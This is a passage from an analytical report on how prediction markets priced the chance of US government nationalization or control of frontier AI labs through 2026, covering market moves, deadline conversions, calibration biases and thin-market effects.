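It isn't clear when the price rose to 65%. If the Pentagon dispute in February 2026 had caused the rise, the price for control of Anthropic should have gone up too, but it was still at 23% in April, although the standing offer to bet on NO may have held it down. June is more likely. Officials were discussing public stakes, commentators were using the word "nationalize" freely, and the government had just restricted Fable 5. Traders were clearly paying attention to the restriction, because CoinRithm listed two other Manifold markets beside this one, on whether Americans would get Fable back before 20 June (8%) and whether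 Europeans would before July (51%). But soft nationalization on Young's market was at 79%, about the same as 18 months earlier. A few large bets could explain the whole rise to 65%.

### Autumn 2026

The latest available market prices on nationalization and public stakes are from June to August 2026, so they can't show how traders reacted to the Super Intelligence Force in October or the midterm elections in November.

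There are good reasons to expect traders to react only slightly to the task force. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet but did not explain what powers the task force would have. Traders had already ignored Genesis, even though it had a budget and a department behind it. Someone who sees the task force as a first step towards central control could reasonably raise their odds by a point or two. A later order giving it authority over the labs would matter much more.

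The midterms matter mainly for outcomes that need a law, such as Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. A president can attempt a Defense Production Act order or a restriction on a model without Congress. If, hypothetically, 8 of the 40 points on Kalshi's control contract depended on Congress passing a law, and the elections made that a quarter more likely, the price should rise by two points. That change would be impossible to distinguish from the unexplained nine-point swings that Octagon AI recorded in April.

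### The moves compared

The table shows how much each price changed and how much it would have changed with the passage of time alone. Where prices are months apart, the delay is an upper limit.

| Event | Question | Move, in points | Expected from time alone | Delay | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's essay, June 2024 | Manifold: control of OpenAI | +15 | 0 | Same day | Probably not; 21% by February 2026 |
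| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Manifold: control of Anthropic | +1 | −4 | Up to ten months | Yes; 23% in April 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Stargate and the new administration, January 2025 | Manifold: control of OpenAI | −7 | −2 | Up to 12 weeks | Yes, and the price fell further |
| Same | Manifold: top lab nationalized | 0 | −1 | No move | No move |
| Same | Manifold: hard nationalization (Young) | +2 | −3 | Up to five months | Yes; 47% in September 2025 |
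| Stargate and new rules, January 2025 | Manifold: Congress funding | −24 | −4 | Up to five weeks | Yes; 4% to 5% that spring |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Manifold: $10 billion project by 2030 (Carlini) | 0 | −3 | No move | No move |
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, February 2026 | Manifold: control of Anthropic | 0 | −3 | No move by April | No move |
| Talks about public stakes, June 2026 | Polymarket: stake in OpenAI | +46 | 0 | Three days | No; 20% by 17 June |
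| Unclear, between February 2025 and June 2026 | CoinRithm: top lab nationalized | +23 | −8 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Super Intelligence Force and midterms, autumn 2026 | No later market price | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

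## How much weight the prices can bear

A price that stays flat through a year of news may be accurate, or it may be flat because nobody is watching it. Kalshi's contract on government control of any AI company or project is a good test case because it involves real money and its June 2026 price of 40 cents is easy to quote as "a 40% chance". Several things could make that price differ from the true probability, and the size of most of these effects can be roughly estimated.

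### Money tied up until 2030

In June 2026 a NO contract cost 62 cents. A well-informed trader who puts the chance of a takeover at 30% would value it at 70 cents and expect to gain 8 cents, or 13%. But the contract doesn't pay out until January 2030, 43 months later, so the expected return is only about 3.5% a year. A savings account pays about as much without the risk of losing everything. The price can therefore stay at 40% even if informed traders think it is ten points too high.

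Interest payments weaken this argument. Since October 2024, Kalshi has paid interest on open positions as well as cash, initially at 4.05% a year and now at 3.50%. That roughly doubles the trader's expected return, to 7%. To qualify, US users need an average balance of at least $250. A trader who held nothing else would need about 400 NO contracts, almost as many as the 419 that Octagon AI counted in the market's whole history, but regular users with other money on the site would qualify anyway.

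For many people 7% is still too little. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) uses 10% a year as the long-run average return on American shares. Kalshi also charges a fee to anyone who accepts an existing offer. According to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), the fee is 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the price, or about 1.6 cents here. After interest and the fee, a trader who wants 10% a year would buy NO at 62 cents only if they put the chance of a takeover below 21%, and YES at 40 cents only if they put it above 52%. Traders whose estimates fall between those figures have no reason to trade, so the price is weak evidence of what they think.

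Tying up money in a bet also pushes prices towards 50%. Ignoring the fee, the trader who puts the probability at 30% would buy YES at 24 cents or less, and would buy NO once YES rose to 44 cents. The price can therefore rise 14 points above their estimate or fall six points below it before they trade. The distances differ because betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it.

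Estimates of this bias vary by a factor of ten. Maresca cites an analysis by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions on Intrade, an earlier exchange. The analysis found that prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when a market had over 100 days to run. In Maresca's own experiment, ten AI traders in a simulated market each had $10,000 and a noisy clue about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They could also put their money in either a safe investment or a risky one. The average pricing error was only 0.72 points higher when the event was two years away instead of four days. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase and raised the share of wealth that the traders kept in contracts from 17% to 62%.

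Maresca suggests that the Intrade figures are larger because distant events are harder to predict, whereas the AI traders got equally good clues for both dates. That explanation is plausible, but the simulation probably understates the problem for a market like Kalshi's. Its software prompted all ten traders in every round, while real people can ignore a market. Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders after a pilot because they rarely took part. As of February 2026, no market longer than about 18 months had resolved since Kalshi began paying interest, so nobody could test that policy on real long-dated contracts.

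### Comparing different deadlines

A 40% chance before 2030 and a 23% chance before 2029 are hard to compare directly. The usual method is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance over *T* years is *P*, the yearly risk is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

For Kalshi's contract, *P* is 0.40 and *T* is 43 months (3.58 years), so *h* is 1 − 0.6^(1/3.58), about 13%. The chance over *S* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*S*. The table uses these formulas to convert the odds on the main takeover questions to the same deadline, assuming no takeover had happened by June 2026.

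| Question | Odds and date | Deadline | Yearly risk | June 2026 to end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRithm: top US lab nationalized | 65%, June 2026 | End of 2030 | 21% | 56% |
| Manifold: hard nationalization of any frontier firm (Young) | 47%, September 2025 | 1 January 2030 | 14% | 41% |
| Kalshi: control of any AI company or project | 40%, June 2026 | 1 January 2030 | 13% | 40% |
| Metaculus: control of any US AI company or project | 23%, June 2026 | End of 2028 | 10% | 30% |
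| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | 14%, April 2026 | End of 2027 | 8% | 27% |
| Manifold: ownership or control of a major lab | 23%, September 2025 | End of 2028 | 8% | 25% |
| Manifold: control of OpenAI or its technologies | 21%, February 2026 | End of 2029 | 6% | 20% |

The range narrows from 14%–65% to 20%–56%. If the risk is constant over time, the extra year accounts for seven percentage points of the 17-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus.

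The risk of a takeover probably rises over time, because most arguments for one depend on AI becoming powerful enough to frighten officials. If the risk is 2% for the rest of 2026, 8% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 22% in 2029, the chance of no takeover before 2029 is 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.85, or 77%. That leaves a 23% chance of a takeover before 2029, and including 2029 raises it to 40%. The 23% and 40% match the Metaculus and Kalshi figures, so the two forecasts may be consistent.

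The risk could also fall. If it comes mainly from one president's willingness to threaten companies, much of it ends in January 2029. A forecaster who thinks so should add very little for the extra year and conclude that the two sites really disagree.

### How accurate prices have been

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket against what happened. Political markets were the least accurate of the subjects studied. Their prices were too close to 50%, so events priced as likely happened more often than the price implied, and those priced as unlikely happened less often.

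Le measures this with a slope, *b*, and gives a formula for correcting a price *p*:

*p*\* = *p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*)

A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged, and a higher slope moves it away from 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run, the slope is 1.73, which turns 40% into 33%. This does not include a further adjustment for whether YES wins too often or too rarely overall. The slope also comes from markets that are mostly about elections and policy decisions with a known date, and it may not hold for a contract with three and a half years to run.

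The correction may also be too large. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for political trades of over 100 contracts but 1.19 for trades of a single contract. If small trades are a better guide to a market that has had 419 contracts in total, the correction lowers 40% to 38%. Le's finding about large trades is surprising, since people who stake more should have better information, and it didn't hold up reliably on Polymarket.

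Bürgi and colleagues also find that Kalshi's cheap contracts are overpriced, but they find the bias weaker in politics than in almost any other category. They count each contract once a day, while Le's main figures give more weight to large trades, which could explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Bürgi and colleagues also look only at the last ten days before a market closes. Neither study can show how far to trust a political price years in advance.

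If 33% is right, it almost closes the gap with Metaculus, whose 23% becomes 30% by 2030 at a constant risk. But it would be a mistake to keep adding corrections until the numbers match. If the risk rises as in the example above, the Metaculus figure already implies 40% by 2030, and lowering Kalshi's price to 33% would put it 7 points below Metaculus.

For very unlikely events, the errors are small in percentage points but large relative to the price. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Jonathan Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* reports a milder bias on Kalshi, where 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time.

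Whether cheap contracts on Polymarket are overpriced depends on how returns are averaged. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculate that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, with a margin of error that includes zero. The loss is 6.3 cents if each contract counts equally, but buyers gained 4.1 cents if contracts on the same event are first grouped together. Buyers of cheap contracts had the worst returns on events with many contracts. Polymarket's listing on government stakes is such an event, since it covers 18 companies, although OpenAI's 16% in July was above the 10-cent limit.

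These results matter most for a low price like the 4% on the nationalization of SpaceX. With a 60% loss rate, the true chance would be 1.6%, and with Polymarket's 19.3% rate, it would be 3.2%. The event is very unlikely either way, but an investor buying insurance against it would overpay greatly at the 60% rate and only slightly at Polymarket's.

### Small orders and few traders

All the YES contracts ever bought in Kalshi's control market would have cost about $168 at 40 cents each. The median transaction on Kalshi is $35, according to Bürgi and colleagues. That would buy 87 of these contracts, about a fifth of the market's total trading, so an ordinary order could move the price by several points. A campaigner who wanted a headline about rising nationalization odds could probably produce one for a small sum. Maresca cites Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that the effects of manipulation can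 last a long time and that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

Published accuracy studies offer little evidence about markets this small. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, which would exclude this one. Among the remaining contracts, the least-traded fifth had the strongest bias, but above that level, more trading didn't bring better prices.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) looks at the 1,000 most heavily traded markets on Polymarket and has usable prices from a week before resolution for 679 of them. In the quarter of markets with the most attention, 89% of those prices were within 25 points of the outcome (0 or 100), compared with 71% in the rest. Part of that gap may come from harder questions in the less popular markets, since a price of 50% always fails this test, even when the event is a true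 coin toss. Trading in the less popular markets was as concentrated as if 10 to 23 equally large traders had done all of it, compared with more than 70 in the popular ones. Even the less popular markets averaged almost $6 million of trading each, while Polymarket's contract on a stake in OpenAI had about $1,000.

Most of the money on these exchanges is bet on other subjects. Astral Codex Ten puts sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. AI markets can attract heavy betting if they resolve soon. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million, more than 20,000 times the size of Kalshi's control market.

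Professional traders have little reason to correct prices in a small market. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* explains that they mostly earn their money by posting offers that other people accept. That requires a steady supply of customers. Becker found that people who accept offers lose 1.12% on average and tend to overpay for YES. If the few buyers in the control market also overpay for YES, its price is too high and no professional is around to bring it down.

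People who want insurance could also raise the price. Astral Codex Ten quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on the three kinds of people who lose money in prediction markets: those with bad opinions, those who pay to learn what others know, and those who are hedging. An investor with most of their savings in AI companies might reasonably pay 40 cents for a contract worth 30 cents, because it pays out if the government takes over one of those companies.

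Even in a busy market with no fees or delays, a price can differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe economist Charles Manski's model, in which every trader has the same budget and bets all of it. For the market to balance at 40 cents, traders with 40% of the money must buy YES and the rest must buy NO. The average belief could then be as low as 16%, if every YES buyer puts the chance at 40% and every NO buyer at 0%, or as high as 64%, if every YES buyer puts it at 100% and every NO buyer at 40%. Real beliefs are unlikely to be so extreme, and in other models, where people bet more cautiously, the average is at or near the price.

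Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, so the main danger is that they forecast once and never update. The question about government control has a "spot scoring time" only four days after it opened, and any score based on that moment doesn't reward later updates. On Manifold the bigger danger is a small number of traders. In early March 2026, Astral Codex Ten compared two questions about whether the midterm elections would be free and fair. A Manifold market with 25 forecasters gave a 41% chance that they wouldn't be, while a similar Metaculus question gave 8%. The rules differed, as they do for nationalization, but probably not by enough to explain the 33-point gap.

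### Insiders and judges

Kalshi bans insider trading, but people near the government are still tempted. In August 2026 Fortune reported that a White House teleprompter operator accused of profiting from bets on Kalshi had left the government, and that the exchange was cracking down on insider trading. Drew describes companies as also scrambling to keep employees from betting on confidential information. A ban would be harder to enforce on Polymarket because its users can trade under pseudonyms.

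Trading by insiders makes prices more accurate, but only once there is a plan to know about, which for a takeover might be days or weeks beforehand. Insiders would also earn very little in a small market. An official who knew of a planned takeover and managed to buy 400 YES contracts at 40 cents would make $240 before fees, a poor return for risking a career. A flat price on the control contract is therefore weak evidence that nobody in Washington is planning a takeover.

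On Manifold, traders also have to allow for mistakes by the market's creator, who judges the outcome and may hold shares in it. If they expect the creator to get one case in ten wrong, whether or not the event happens, an event with a 30% chance should trade at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%, and an event with a 5% chance at 14%. Doubt about the judge therefore pushes prices towards 50%, as locked-up money does, and raises the prices of the least likely events most. Traders should allow for more error when the criteria are vaguer.

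### Questions that have already resolved

Few questions about nationalization or a state AI project have reached their deadlines. Octagon AI has no record of an earlier resolution in Kalshi's series on government control. At least four such questions or answers on Manifold have passed their deadlines, and all should have resolved NO under their rules.

| Event | Deadline | Earlier odds |
|---|---|---|
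| Congress funds a Manhattan-style AI programme | 30 June 2025 | 32% (January 2025) |
| First US AI lab nationalized | "By 2025" | 10% (early 2025) |
| American or Chinese $10 billion AI project (Carlini) | "By 2026" | 34% (July 2025) |
| DPA used to compel Anthropic | 1 July 2026 | 13% (March 2026) |

Milder events did happen, but neither the designation of Anthropic nor Trump's use of the Defense Production Act for weedkiller and missile parts gave the government control of a lab.

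The four NOs are weak evidence that the odds were too high. If all four prices were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance of four NOs was 0.68 × 0.90 × 0.66 × 0.87, or 35%. If the true chances were half as high, it was 62%. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now give the lower odds a 64% chance of being right. The 42% on Carlini's "by 2027" answer, which expires at the end of December 2026, is a harder test.

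The NOs are even weaker evidence about 2030. If a forecaster thinks yearly takeover risks of 5% and 13% are equally likely, a year without a takeover raises the probability of the lower risk only to 52%, because such a year has a 95% chance under the lower risk and an 87% chance under the higher one. Early years without a takeover are even less informative if the risk rises as AI improves. The earlier example has a 40% chance of a takeover before 2030, but a 90% chance of none before 2028.

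A NO would be much stronger evidence if the conditions expected to cause a takeover had already arrived. If officials came to believe AI would soon decide military contests, as Aschenbrenner expects, and still left the labs in private hands for a year, forecasters who share his view should lower their odds sharply. None of the four questions in the table tested this scenario.
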